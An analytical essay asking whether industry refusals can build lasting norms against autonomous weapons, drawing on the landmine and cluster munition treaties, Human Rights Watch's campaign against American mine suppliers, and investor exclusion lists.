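# Can industry refusals build lasting norms against autonomous weapons?

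## The weapons, the treaties and what counts as a lasting norm

Most of the world's governments have renounced antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions by treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, dates from 1997, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. The campaigners who pressed governments for these treaties also pressed manufacturers to stop making the weapons and investors to avoid the firms that continued. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. No treaty bans them, but some AI and robotics companies have refused to supply or power them. Whether such refusals can help make a weapon unacceptable, and keep it so, depends partly on what the earlier refusals and bans achieved and partly on how one defines "lasting".

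### Three kinds of weapon

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and capable of injuring or killing. Such a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child sets it off, and it can stay live for years after the army that laid it has gone. The definition excludes mines meant for vehicles, even if they carry a device that detonates them when tampered with. In 1997, according to the Arms Control Association, the Clinton administration wanted to change the definition so that the United States could keep some antitank weapons with antipersonnel components, but the states that favored a ban refused.

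The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the research arm of the campaigns against both weapons, counted 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 2024, the most since 2020. Nine in ten were civilians, and almost half of those were children. The count includes vehicle mines and other unexploded ordnance, so it overstates the harm from antipersonnel mines alone, but it does show how long the harm continues after the fighting ends. The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) lists 1,602 casualties in Syria for 2025, more than twice as many as in any other country, as people returned home to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government.

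A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters smaller explosive submunitions over an area. These endanger civilians during the attack and afterwards, because some fail to explode and lodge in trees, on rooftops and in the soil. Hunt (2020), in *Stigmatizing Cluster Munitions*, reports that civilians made up more than 85 percent of recorded casualties over the previous decade. Hunt works for Mines Action Canada, a campaigning group, but some of the criticism comes from soldiers. The US Army's 3rd Infantry Division listed cluster munitions among its "battlefield losers" after the invasion of Iraq, and unexploded submunitions killed American troops. An army gives up a weapon more easily if it doubts the weapon's value, which makes it harder to tell how much stigma influenced the decision.

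The legal definition is narrower than the everyday one. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) covers conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It leaves out munitions that dispense smoke, flares or chaff, those with purely electronic effects, and those made only for air defense. It also leaves out a munition that has all five of these features:

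- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to go off as intended;
- each also has an electronic feature that makes it inoperable, for instance when a battery runs down.

The stated purpose of this exclusion is to spare weapons that avoid both indiscriminate area effects and unexploded submunitions. The third feature is awkward for the debate over autonomous weapons. A submunition that looks for its own target after release, with nobody approving the strike, does on a small scale what opponents of autonomous weapons object to, yet in 2008 the negotiators treated its sensor as part of the solution to the harm cluster munitions cause.

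Whether such a submunition counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) describe these systems as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and report that states still disagree over the definition after more than a decade of talks. People fear that a machine will attack those whom the laws of war protect, and that no human will be held responsible. When UN human rights experts and campaign groups first raised the alarm, between 2010 and 2013, they were arguing from predictions, whereas campaigners against mines could point to amputees. The autonomous systems then in service had troubled few people, and Blanchard and Goussac suggest that this lack of public outrage may explain why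 governments responded without much urgency.

### What the treaties forbid, and how a state gets out

Both treaties open with nearly the same promise. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty, as published by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer antipersonnel mines. The 2008 convention makes this promise for cluster munitions. Both bans apply even in a war of self-defense. Members must also destroy their stocks and clear contaminated land. For cluster munitions, they have eight years to destroy stocks and ten to clear land, and both deadlines can be extended. A government that has destroyed its stocks and later regrets joining must build a new arsenal or find a supplier still willing to sell it one.

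Each treaty also forbids its members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do anything it prohibits. This clause affects business most. It binds states, which must impose criminal penalties for violations by people or on territory under their control. What counts as assistance is debatable. Many governments think it includes investment in manufacturers, and Hunt counted 11 countries that had passed laws to that effect by 2020. These rules can reach a factory in a country outside the treaty only through its foreign owners, lenders and suppliers.

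Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention is a compromise, made because members fight alongside the United States, which has not joined. A member's forces may take part in operations with a non-member that might use cluster munitions, but the member may not use or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use where the choice of munition is its alone. The same article obliges members to spread the norm by urging other states to join and making their "best efforts" to discourage use.

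States can easily leave these treaties in peacetime. Under Article 20 of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a state must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General as depositary and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. Its withdrawal takes effect six months later, but if it is at war at that point, it stays bound until the war ends. The Mine Ban Treaty has the same rule. A government can therefore leave because it expects an invasion, but not once the invasion has begun. Ukraine, which was already a member when Russia attacked it, has instead tried to "suspend the operation" of the Mine Ban Treaty. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) describes this as unlawful.

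### How a norm spreads

Supporters of the two treaties say they not only bind their members but also created a norm, a shared standard of what states ought not to do, that also constrains governments that never signed. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) proposed the usual account of how norms form, the "norm life cycle", in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a few months after the mine ban opened for signature.

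A norm first emerges when people with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, persuade others that something most people regard as normal is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, had to persuade generals that captured doctors should not be treated as spoils of war. He helped found the organization that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from, and since they can seldom force powerful states to do anything, they rely on argument, images and shame. Usually the new standard must then be written into specific international rules, which define what counts as a violation and help supporters coordinate their disapproval.

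Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of all states, though some states count for more than others. The critical states are those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France both produced mines, so they gave something up when they backed the ban in mid-1997, unlike countries that denounced mines but neither made nor used them. About 60 governments supported a ban by May of that year, and more than 120 signed the treaty in December.

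That rush is the cascade. Early adopters mostly act because their own citizens push them, while later ones follow other states because they want to look legitimate, belong or be well thought of. Finnemore and Sikkink's best numbers are for votes for women, which took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries and then reached some 48 more in twenty years, often with little or no domestic campaigning.

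The last stage is internalization, when people stop debating the norm. Hardly anyone now asks whether armies should spare medics. Much of this acceptance comes from professional training and habit, because officers and officials learn the rule as part of the job and then apply it without thinking.

A norm may not get that far. The temperance movement shared many of its organizers with the suffrage movement but never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink also admit that nobody has a good theory of why tipping happens or can predict when it will, so the one-third figure is best treated as a rule of thumb drawn from past cases. In 1998, they could observe the mine ban's cascade but could not know whether it would last. Governments can also sign a treaty without accepting its norm. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, warn of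 "norm signalling", where a government professes a norm for the sake of its reputation without changing what it does.

Companies barely appear in the norm life cycle, apart from a footnote mentioning that environmental activists sometimes lobby polluters directly, as in a campaign over McDonald's packaging. Sweijs and Romansky give companies a larger role. They distinguish the norms that governments promote for states from the standards that non-state actors set, and argue that these standards can also constrain behavior. They also think a norm spreads more easily when others can check whether anyone is breaking it. That puts military AI at a disadvantage, because armed forces keep it secret and a software change can alter what a weapon does without altering how it looks.

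### Stigma beyond the membership

Stigma is disapproval strong enough to make any link to a weapon damaging, even where the weapon is legal. It can affect even a state that never signed the treaty. Allies that did sign may object to joint operations or refuse to let the weapons cross their territory. Banks may refuse to serve the manufacturer, and officials may dislike having to defend the weapon in public.

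There is some evidence that weapons treaties influence governments that have not joined them. In 2019, 144 states voted for a UN resolution supporting the cluster munitions convention and only Russia voted against. Hunt's membership figures imply that at least twenty or so of the states in favor had not signed the convention. Hunt also recounts stories of diplomats from non-signatory countries who admitted that reports of their countries' use of the weapon were true, but privately asked campaigners to stop publicizing it. These are anecdotes from an interested party, though such evidence would be hard to collect any other way. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower argues that the mine ban treaty also changed the conduct of non-members, including the United States. E-International Relations' *Review* gives a more guarded account of Bower's later book, in which some non-members now accept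 a total ban as an eventual goal, while others seek legal arrangements that would still permit some uses of mines.

The American record on cluster munitions is weaker evidence than it first appears that a treaty's stigma can restrain countries that haven't joined it, because the change began before the 2008 treaty. World Politics Review noted in July 2023, as the first American cluster munitions reached Ukraine, that the United States had largely given up using the weapon since the treaty. But according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's country profile *United States*, American forces last used it in Iraq in 2003, apart from a single attack in Yemen in 2009, and the United States last budgeted for new ones in 2007. The campaign that led to the treaty may have contributed to the change, as may the army's own disappointment with the weapon. The treaty itself cannot have started the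 change, though it may have helped to sustain it.

### What a refusal can do

A refusal is a company's public decision not to make, supply or permit something for a given weapon or use. Its supply effect is the change it causes in the weapon's availability, price or delivery time for the buyer. Hunt reports that at least two makers of cluster munitions in non-member states stopped production and cited the investment climate. An army that had bought from them then had to find another source or rely on its existing stocks, which could be ample. In 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from stocks it had stopped adding to years before.

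The norm effect is the change a refusal causes in the beliefs and conduct of others, including states and rival firms. For example, a robotics company might turn down a weapons contract and give its reasons, leading a competitor that nobody has approached to adopt the same policy. That is a norm effect even if the ministry fills the order elsewhere within a week. Conversely, a manufacturer that quietly drops a product because it loses money may leave its customers short without changing anyone's mind. Finnemore and Sikkink's point about critical states probably applies to firms too, so a refusal should count for more when the company could have made the weapon and had a buyer waiting.

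Refusals also differ in what would end them. A company makes a categorical refusal if it will not let its software choose human targets, however accurate the software becomes. It makes a conditional refusal if it declines because the software still makes too many mistakes, and that refusal lapses when the error rate falls far enough. A conditional refusal is easier to defend to an engineer or a general because it rests on something measurable, but the buyer can dispute the measurement or pay for the improvement.

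Governments also make conditional promises, and a Pentagon policy on cluster munitions shows the risk. For about a decade, the policy was that after 2018 American forces would not use cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Better fuses would have met that standard. The Pentagon dropped the policy in November 2017, a year before the deadline.

### Four tests of a lasting norm

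The most basic test of a norm is whether it outlasts the leaders who adopted it. The 1 percent rule failed that test, because one administration made it and another revoked it. A company faces the same test when its founder leaves, or when new owners are offered a large contract. Until then, outsiders have no good way to tell a norm from one person's conviction.

A lasting norm should also influence actors who never agreed to it. The evidence for this influence is a change in conduct that treaty membership, the market and the weapon's military value cannot together explain. As the American case shows, such a change is hard to establish.

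Where a norm has force, those who break it hide what they do or make excuses. Finnemore and Sikkink apply this to the American insistence on keeping mines in South Korea. They argue that without a norm against mines, Washington would have had no need to explain itself. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) describes more recent cases involving two members of the treaty. Cambodia denied Thai allegations that its soldiers had laid mines along their border in July 2025, and Ukraine says it is still investigating reports that its forces used them around Izium in 2022. Denials are easy to make, and an innocent government would issue one too, so they are better evidence that an accusation hurts than that anyone has stopped using the weapon. Open use by a government that sees nothing to excuse is a clearer sign, in this case that the norm lacks force.

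A norm is tested hardest when the perceived military threat rises. A state that expects no war can easily renounce a weapon, and a company can easily decline military work while its government feels safe and has other suppliers. The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members in late 2025, just before Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, completed their withdrawals. The great majority of members stayed, but few of them have a neighbor they consider as threatening, so the number that stayed is weaker evidence of a lasting norm than it first appears.

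## Why some landmine suppliers gave up the business and others refused

In 1996 and 1997, 34 American companies wrote to Human Rights Watch about their part in making antipersonnel mines. The group had told them it was about to publish their names and had asked them to promise never to do such work again. Half promised and half declined. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) quotes most of the replies, often at length, and they show companies deciding whether to give up a weapon that their own government still considered legitimate. Hardly any of them had an order to turn down at the time, so it is difficult to tell how much the promises mattered.

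### Tracing the suppliers

No American company made an antipersonnel mine from start to finish. The Pentagon usually gave the contract to one large firm, the prime contractor, which bought parts from many others. Final assembly often took place in Army-owned ammunition plants run by private companies, such as Thiokol in Louisiana and Mason & Hanger in Iowa. The parts makers were mostly unknown to the public. In 1994 the Pentagon named 21 of them to a congressman.

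Human Rights Watch found many of the others through a lawsuit over allegedly faulty goods sold to the Army. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a substantial share of whatever the suit recovers, according to New York Law Journal's *Guarding Against False Claims Act Suits* (1995). Six people sued Accudyne, a munitions company in Janesville, Wisconsin, under the act. According to the appeals judge Easterbrook, they alleged that Accudyne had failed to test some of the electronics for a mine system properly and had supplied false data about them. The court file contained Accudyne's invoices, which listed its suppliers and linked their parts to particular mines. They showed, for instance, that in April 1990 Accudyne took delivery of 6,005 resistor networks from Allen-Bradley for the Volcano, a system that scatters mines over an area.

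The researchers' second source was a database of federal contracts compiled by the market research company Eagle Eye Publishing. They searched it for every award since 1985 under the government's purchasing code for landmines. The database's contract values are a rough guide to what a company earned from antipersonnel mines, because it leaves out subcontracts and seldom separates antipersonnel mines from antitank mines. With some further requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the list came to 47 companies in 23 states.

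Human Rights Watch wrote to these companies that it would release the list on behalf of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, which aimed to stigmatize the companies on it and would call on shareholders and other citizens to act. Human Rights Watch would also name the companies that had renounced the business, and it urged each company to renounce it before publication. Doing so would change how the list described a company but would not keep its name out. When several companies denied any involvement, the researchers sent them copies of the invoices or of Pentagon records.

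By April 1997, 17 companies had renounced future involvement in landmines, 17 had declined in writing to do so, and 13 had sent no written reply. *Fields of Nightmares* (Hogendoorn, 1998) gives later counts of 19, 16 and 12, respectively.

These totals are rough because Human Rights Watch counted subsidiaries inconsistently. Alliant Techsystems, the largest mine contractor, answered for itself and two subsidiaries, and Human Rights Watch counted that as three refusals. Hughes Aircraft answered for three subsidiaries that had worked on mines, but Human Rights Watch counted its promise once. Vishay Intertechnology and its subsidiary Dale Electronics appear as two refusals. The 17 refusals probably represent about 14 decisions.

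### Parts with many uses

Many of the companies on the list did not consider themselves mine makers. They sold resistors, diodes and capacitors, which go into pagers and refrigerators as well as weapons. Vishay argued most fully against making promises about such dual-use parts. It sold standard components to manufacturers and distributors, often without knowing who would end up with them or why, so it thought a promise would be "pointless". It also hinted that it might sue over any false statement that hurt its shareholders. After Human Rights Watch faxed it the Accudyne invoices, Vishay replied that it could not control what buyers did with its components.

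Human Rights Watch was skeptical of companies' claims of ignorance, partly because several changed their account after searching their own files. Vishay's competitors Kemet and ASC Capacitors sold much the same class of part and had the same trouble tracing it to its final use, yet both made the promise. ASC added that it had stopped making the capacitor used in mines. A supplier of dual-use parts can promise not to sell to a customer it knows is building a weapon, even if it cannot guarantee that none of its parts will end up in one.

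In September 1996 a Human Rights Watch researcher visited Tecnovar, a former mine maker in southern Italy, and saw sacks of General Electric plastic powder. Tecnovar then wrote that General Electric's Dutch and American subsidiaries had supplied enough plastic and rubber for 1.6 million antipersonnel mines between 1979 and 1993, and that all its suppliers knew what it produced. Most of those mines went to Egypt, which included 2,000 mines of the same type in an arms sale to Rwanda in 1992. General Electric could hardly have foreseen the sale to Rwanda, but if Tecnovar is right, it knew it was supplying a mine factory.

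### Motorola's promise

Motorola was the first supplier to renounce the business. In 1995 a documentary crew in Cambodia filmed a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip. The company began an internal investigation and talks with Human Rights Watch and a veterans' group. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told Motorola that its parts were in American mines too, and an internal audit confirmed this. In July, Motorola announced that it would do "everything reasonably possible" to make sure it did not "knowingly sell" any part "intended for use in an antipersonnel mine".

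Each of those phrases limits the promise. "Knowingly" excludes a sale to a distributor who keeps quiet about the customer, and could give a sales department a reason not to ask. "Intended for use" excludes a general-purpose chip that somebody later diverts. "Reasonably possible" requires only as much effort as the company considers reasonable. Human Rights Watch does not establish whether the chip in the Cambodian mine reached China through middlemen. If it did, the same thing could have happened again without Motorola breaking its new promise.

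Motorola promised only reasonable efforts to carry out its refusal, but the refusal was categorical, because no improvement in the mine would have lifted it. It covered even "smart" mines, which the Pentagon was defending at the time and which blow themselves up after a set period, usually between four and 48 hours. Motorola also wrote a forty-page guideline and sent it to its plants in the United States and abroad. For parts like diodes, the guideline matters more than the public statement, because the person who decides whether to fill an order is unlikely to be the one who talks to campaigners.

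Other companies soon adopted Motorola's wording. S W Electronics, Siliconix, Kemet and Microsemi all promised to do "everything reasonably possible" in nearly identical sentences. The president of AVX said it would take "the same position Motorola has", and TLSI endorsed Motorola's policy. Human Rights Watch concluded that Motorola had influenced many of the 16 companies that followed, and that the smaller ones in particular looked to it for moral leadership. The similar wording is weak evidence of that influence, because the group's own letter had quoted Motorola's sentence and said it hoped others would copy the policy. But the letter did not guarantee that companies would sign, and it probably helped that a large and respected electronics firm had signed first.

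### The companies that would not promise

Alliant, a Minnesota munitions company spun off from Honeywell, had the most at stake. It won $336 million in mine contracts from 1985 to 1995, and its subsidiary Accudyne won an estimated $150 million more. Its chief executive, Richard Schwartz, praised the international campaign for drawing attention to "a terrible problem" but denied that Alliant had any part in the problem. He blamed governments that broke international law and said campaigners should spend their resources on stigmatizing them. Alliant made self-destructing mines, and it maintained that American forces had used such mines only in combat and with discipline. CAPCO, a Colorado supplier, sent Human Rights Watch the same four arguments word for word.

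The argument from self-destruction has some merit, because a mine that destroys itself within two days will not maim a farmer ten years later. Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business* (2005) quotes the group's reply that some of these mines fail to self-destruct, that forces scatter them in great numbers over areas too large to map or mark, and that until they explode they endanger soldiers and civilians alike, just as older mines do. Whoever is right about the failure rate, Alliant defended its product by its design, while the campaign objected to any mine that its victim sets off.

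Raytheon objected to making pledges in general. It said it had only ever been a minor supplier of transistors for mines and had since sold that business. It said it understood the cause and Motorola's statement, including what it called the statement's "flexibility". But as a rule it did not "broadly and formally renounce participation in businesses", even one it had left. Parlex, a smaller company, also had no plans to make mine parts and had a policy against blanket statements.

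Lockheed Martin disputed the facts, demanding that Human Rights Watch take it off the list and saying that it had not produced landmines since the Vietnam era. But the Pentagon credited it with work on four antipersonnel mine systems, and the contract database showed $52 million in awards to its New Jersey operation between 1985 and 1990, though some or all of that may have been for antitank mines. Lockheed then said that the Pentagon had cleared it, but never produced the evidence. In its last letter, it said it had made no mine components "since the 1980s", conceding some earlier involvement, and made no commitment about the future.

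General Electric said only that it knew of no active contracts and no current direct sales to mine makers. When Human Rights Watch asked about past dealings, the company took five weeks to repeat that statement, adding that its name on an old government list was irrelevant. Later, in 2000–2001, shareholders proposed a resolution asking the company to renounce mines and cluster bombs, and argued that investors would never notice the lost revenue. The resolution won 3.3 percent of the vote, according to Trillium's *General Electric*.

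AAI, a Maryland contractor, had made a device for dispensing mines. In August 1996 it told Human Rights Watch that it did not manufacture landmine systems or components and did not intend to. The group took this as a renunciation and wrote back to congratulate the company. Three weeks later, a member of AAI's communications staff asked by fax that the company be left off the list of those renouncing mines.

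AAI's first letter is hard to tell apart from some of the replies that Human Rights Watch accepted. Hughes said that it had "no intention" of being involved with antipersonnel mines in the future, and Olin Ordnance said that it would not seek to participate in the mine business. AAI had apparently given up the business too, and a buyer looking for a mine dispenser would have fared no better with AAI than with a company on the approved list. AAI differed mainly in being unwilling to appear in public as an opponent of the weapon, which was the only part of a refusal that might have influenced anyone else.

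### What the promises cost

The contract awards that Human Rights Watch found do not fit the explanation that lost sales drove the companies' decisions. If they had, the companies with the largest contracts should have refused to give up the business, and those with the smallest should have promised to give it up.

| Company | Mine contracts, antipersonnel and antitank | Answer by April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
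| Alliant Techsystems | $336.5 million, 1985–95 | Declined |
| Accudyne (owned by Alliant) | about $150 million, 1985–95 | Declined, through Alliant |
| Olin Ordnance (formerly Aerojet) | $86.2 million, 1985–92 | Renounced |
| Hughes Aircraft | $58.6 million, 1987–93 | Renounced |
| Lockheed Martin | about $53 million, 1985–90 | Declined |
| Dyno Nobel | $45.7 million, 1985–94 | Renounced |
| Nomura Enterprise | $21.5 million, 1986–95 | Declined |
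| Quantic Industries | $1.3 million, 1987 | Declined |
| AAI | $750,000, 1985 | Declined |
| General Electric | $667,000, 1989–92 | Declined |
| S W Electronics | $378,000, 1994 | Renounced |

Past contracts are a poor guide to what a company expected to earn, and by 1996 most of these companies could expect to earn nothing from mines. Congress had already closed the foreign market with a law, signed by President George H. W. Bush in October 1992, that suspended exports of antipersonnel mines for a year. Congress kept extending the moratorium, and in January 1997 the Clinton administration declared it permanent. Alliant was the only company to lobby hard against it. The company claimed that American producers would lose between $500 million and $650 million in overseas sales, about twenty times what five foreign buyers had paid for American scatterable mines between 1985 and 1992. The figure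 was a lobbyist's estimate of a market that did not yet exist, but it suggests that Alliant expected to make its money from exports.

The domestic market was closing too. In October 1994, almost two years before Motorola's announcement, a Pentagon official told Representative Lane Evans that the department planned to buy no antipersonnel mines through at least fiscal year 2004. The last orders replaced mines used in the 1991 Gulf War. Human Rights Watch believed in 1997 that production had stopped in November 1996, but later accounts differ. Human Rights Watch's *Americas* gives late 1996 or early 1997. In *Meet the people who make land mines*, an Accudyne spokesman told Capello that his company had stopped in May 1997. Whichever date is right, the companies that wrote in August and September 1996 were giving up at most a few more months of work. The Pentagon had 14 million antipersonnel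 mines in stock and no pressing need for more.

Human Rights Watch judged that mines were not a significant source of income for any American company, and the same spokesman called them "a very small part of our business". That is easy to believe of General Electric, which had $79 billion in annual sales, but less obviously true of Accudyne taken alone, since $150 million over eleven years is nearly $14 million a year for a firm with 325 employees. But Accudyne had other work to look forward to. The Pentagon asked Alliant to redesign the Volcano, which had always carried both antipersonnel and antitank mines, to carry only antitank mines. Capello reports that Alliant and Accudyne had contracts to produce it until July 1999.

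At least one supplier refused to continue landmine work for a current customer. In September 1996 Marlene Messin, the president of Plastic Products in Lindstrom, Minnesota, wrote that her sales engineer was telling Accudyne that the company would no longer mold parts for landmines and would return the tooling once the two companies had worked out an arrangement. This is the clearest refusal in the correspondence. But Accudyne could then have given the tooling to another molder, and Human Rights Watch does not report that any company's refusal delayed a mine order.

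The refusals may have helped Alliant, the largest holdout. Capello points out that only Alliant, Accudyne and Hughes had assembled mine fuzes, so Hughes's departure might leave the other two with the whole American market. The Pentagon still found willing contractors for its next mine system, Spider, which could be set to let the victim trigger it. Alliant and Textron developed Spider, and a principal subcontractor was Day & Zimmermann, one of the 13 companies that had never replied in writing. Komp (2006), in *Landmine Abolitionists Balk at Pentagon's Pursuit of 'Alternatives'*, reports that Alliant and Textron received $31.1 million to produce the system.

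### Principle or lost business

On this evidence, the refusals had almost no effect on the supply of mines. Their effect on norms is harder to dismiss, although there are many reasons to doubt it. Kalmus and Associates, a circuit board supplier, first told the group in a handwritten note that it had been out of the program for over three years and expected no more orders. A month later it faxed a formal promise never to knowingly take part. ASC had no open orders when it renounced the business, and Hughes had built its mine system between 1987 and 1992. Many of these companies won public praise for giving up business they no longer had. They were also following their government's declared goal. In 1994 President Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines, though his administration never banned their production and did not join the treaty that other states concluded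 in 1997.

Dyno Nobel, an explosives company in Utah, does not easily fit that account. In August 1996 it reserved the right to supply mine components again in "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. The Norwegian state owned a majority of Dyno's Norwegian parent company and had banned mine production at home. When Norwegian journalists learned that Dyno was about to appear on the list, they asked their government whether it would let an American subsidiary get around the rules. Within days Dyno declared that it was not making components for antipersonnel mines and would not do so in future. The market for mines had not changed between August and September. Dyno dropped its exception because the publicity embarrassed an owner that had already accepted the norm.

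The companies that refused also showed signs of the stigma. None of the replies that Human Rights Watch quotes defends mines that stay live in a field for decades. Alliant defended a different kind of mine, Lockheed denied having made any, and General Electric would not discuss it. Vishay was worried enough about being named to mention damages. Companies that saw nothing shameful in the trade could have said so, as Nomura more or less did when it wrote that the country had to be able to defend itself.

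If the promise cost companies nothing because they had no orders to lose, skeptics still have to explain why 30 of them withheld it. Some may have ignored a letter from strangers, or followed a lawyer's advice never to bind the company without being paid for it. Others probably worried about their standing with the Pentagon, which still stocked and defended landmines. A trade journal, *Electronic Engineering Times*, praised Motorola but predicted that critics would accuse it of judging its customers' morals. That accusation would worry a defense contractor more than a maker of pagers. But concern about the Pentagon doesn't explain every decision, since Olin made the promise even though its parent company ranked 28th among Pentagon contractors, while General Electric, which ranked 96th, did not.

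In April 2000, Human Rights Watch wrote again to 27 companies that had not agreed to give up the business. The Mine Ban Treaty was more than two years old, and nobody in the United States had made an antipersonnel mine for about three years, so companies had less to lose than ever by making the promise. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* records one change of mind, by Quantic Industries. Its president had written in 1996 that these were "political decisions", but the company now had a policy of not "knowingly selling" any product intended for an antipersonnel mine.

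## How investor exclusion lists put pressure on cluster munition makers

Human Rights Watch pressed landmine suppliers by threatening to publish their names. Campaigners against cluster munitions also went to the manufacturers' shareholders and lenders, asking banks, insurers and pension funds to adopt exclusion lists, published lists of companies whose securities an investor will not hold. A pension fund does not need cluster munitions and gives up little by avoiding the handful of firms that make them, so it is easier to persuade than a manufacturer or a defense ministry. If enough investors agreed, the makers might decide that the weapon was no longer worth the trouble.

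Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions* names six firms that stopped between 2009 and 2018, and a seventh, Hanwha of South Korea, sold its cluster munitions business in 2020. The campaigners give investors part of the credit. The companies gave various reasons, and those that explained their decisions most fully seem to have had few orders left.

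### Finding the makers

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil revenue abroad. It has had rules for excluding companies since 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines*. The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund, and until late 2025 a separate Council on Ethics advised on which companies to exclude.

The text of the Council's inquiry into Hanwha, which Stop Explosive Investments reproduces, describes a picture of a Hanwha "Scattering Bomb", apparently a canister full of submunitions. The Council also found a report in a Jane's weapons database that Hanwha had exhibited a rocket launcher with cluster munitions at an Abu Dhabi arms fair in February 2007. It then had Norges Bank write to ask Hanwha whether it made such weapons. Hanwha confirmed in writing that it did, and the fund excluded it. A large shareholder can get answers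 from a company that might ignore a campaigner's questions.

PAX, a Dutch peace organization, ran a similar search on a larger scale and published the results almost every year from 2009. *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018) describes the method. A company qualified if it had made cluster munitions, or essential parts for them, since states adopted the treaty in May 2008, regardless of their share of its sales. PAX accepted as evidence a contract or delivery reported in a trade journal or company publication, a line in a government budget, or recent advertising that nothing contradicted.

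LIG Nex1, a South Korean missile maker, did not respond to PAX's inquiries. But South Korea's arms procurement agency had released an animation and a test video of the company's new ship-launched missile, and both showed small, scattered impacts. The treaty exempts only munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, so PAX could rule out the exemption by counting the explosions.

In other cases the evidence was old. A representative of Avibras, a Brazilian rocket maker, said in 2010 that cluster munitions brought in $60 million to $70 million a year. In 2018 PAX did not know whether Avibras still made its older cluster rockets, but added the company to its list because it had made them after May 2008 and had never said it would stop. A listed company that still had investors could get off the list only by announcing publicly that it had left the business. This rule gave companies that had quietly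 stopped production a reason to renounce the weapons publicly. Under the same rule, AAI would have stayed on the list, because it had given up making mine dispensers but did not want to appear among the companies renouncing mines.

### From one list to many

Few investors have the resources to study arms fair brochures, so they copy those who do. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* reports that hundreds of other investors came to use the Norwegian fund's guidelines and its Council's work as a guide. PAX encouraged this copying by listing institutions that still financed the makers in a "Hall of Shame" and those with strict policies in a "Hall of Fame". By 2018 Beenes and Uiterwaal had found 110 institutions with a public policy against investing in cluster munition makers, and judged 48 of these policies free of gaps. Large commercial banks such as HSBC and Mitsubishi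 UFJ also had policies, but with exceptions that PAX criticized. Of the 48 institutions with strict policies, only the American asset manager Eventide came from a country that had not joined the treaty.

Some governments made exclusion compulsory. In 2007, a year before the treaty existed, Belgium made it illegal to finance companies that produce antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions. The law also required the government to publish a list of those companies, but more than ten years later it still had not done so. Belgian banks had to rely on private lists like PAX's to identify the companies the law covered. By 2018, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland were among the countries that had passed their own laws on such investments.

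PAX's totals seem to show investors pulling out of cluster munition producers. Its first report, which BankTrack summarizes, found at least 138 institutions investing in eight producers. AFP (2013) reported that the sum invested had fallen from $43 billion to $24 billion within a year. Between the 2017 and 2018 editions, the sum fell again, from $31 billion to $8.7 billion, and the number of investors fell from 166 to 88.

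Most of these declines happened because companies left the list. The 2013 total fell because Lockheed Martin had stopped making cluster munitions, and the 2018 total fell largely because the American companies Textron and Orbital ATK had done the same. Of the 104 investors that disappeared from the Hall of Shame in 2018, 63 had been there only for their holdings in one or both of those companies, so they could drop off without selling any shares. Another 26 had made loans or provided services too long ago to count, and 15 had holdings that fell below the reporting threshold.

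The billions PAX reported include every share, bond and loan in each company as a whole, so they don't measure what anyone spent on cluster munitions. PAX reasoned that a firm can move money freely between its divisions, and in nine editions it never found a loan made specifically for producing the weapon. That reasoning is sound, but it means that an investment in a conglomerate with a small munitions plant counts as much as an equal investment in a firm that makes nothing else. Stop Explosive Investments notes that PAX ended the series in 2018, so there is no later total.

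### What exclusion costs a company

When a pension fund sells its shares in an arms company, another investor buys them and the company has as much cash as before. Exclusion hurts the company only if the remaining investors demand a discount to buy the unwanted shares. A lower share price means a higher expected return for the buyer, and the company must then offer that higher return, known as the cost of capital, whenever it raises new money.

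*The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) looked for such a discount by comparing American "sin stocks", the shares of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, with shares of similar companies in other industries. Pension funds and other institutions that answer to the public held less of the sin stocks, and fewer analysts covered them. Between 1965 and 2006, the sin stocks also returned roughly 3 percentage points more per year than their peers. This large premium is the best evidence that moral disapproval can make capital more expensive.

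The premium may have other causes. Hong and Kacperczyk point out that tobacco companies faced a greater risk of lawsuits, for which investors would want compensation. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) found that the premium disappeared after allowing for how profitable the companies were and how cautiously they expanded. Even if disapproval does explain the premium, it was found in whole industries that investors had shunned for decades. A conglomerate can escape that disapproval by dropping one bomb, an option that a cigarette company doesn't have with cigarettes.

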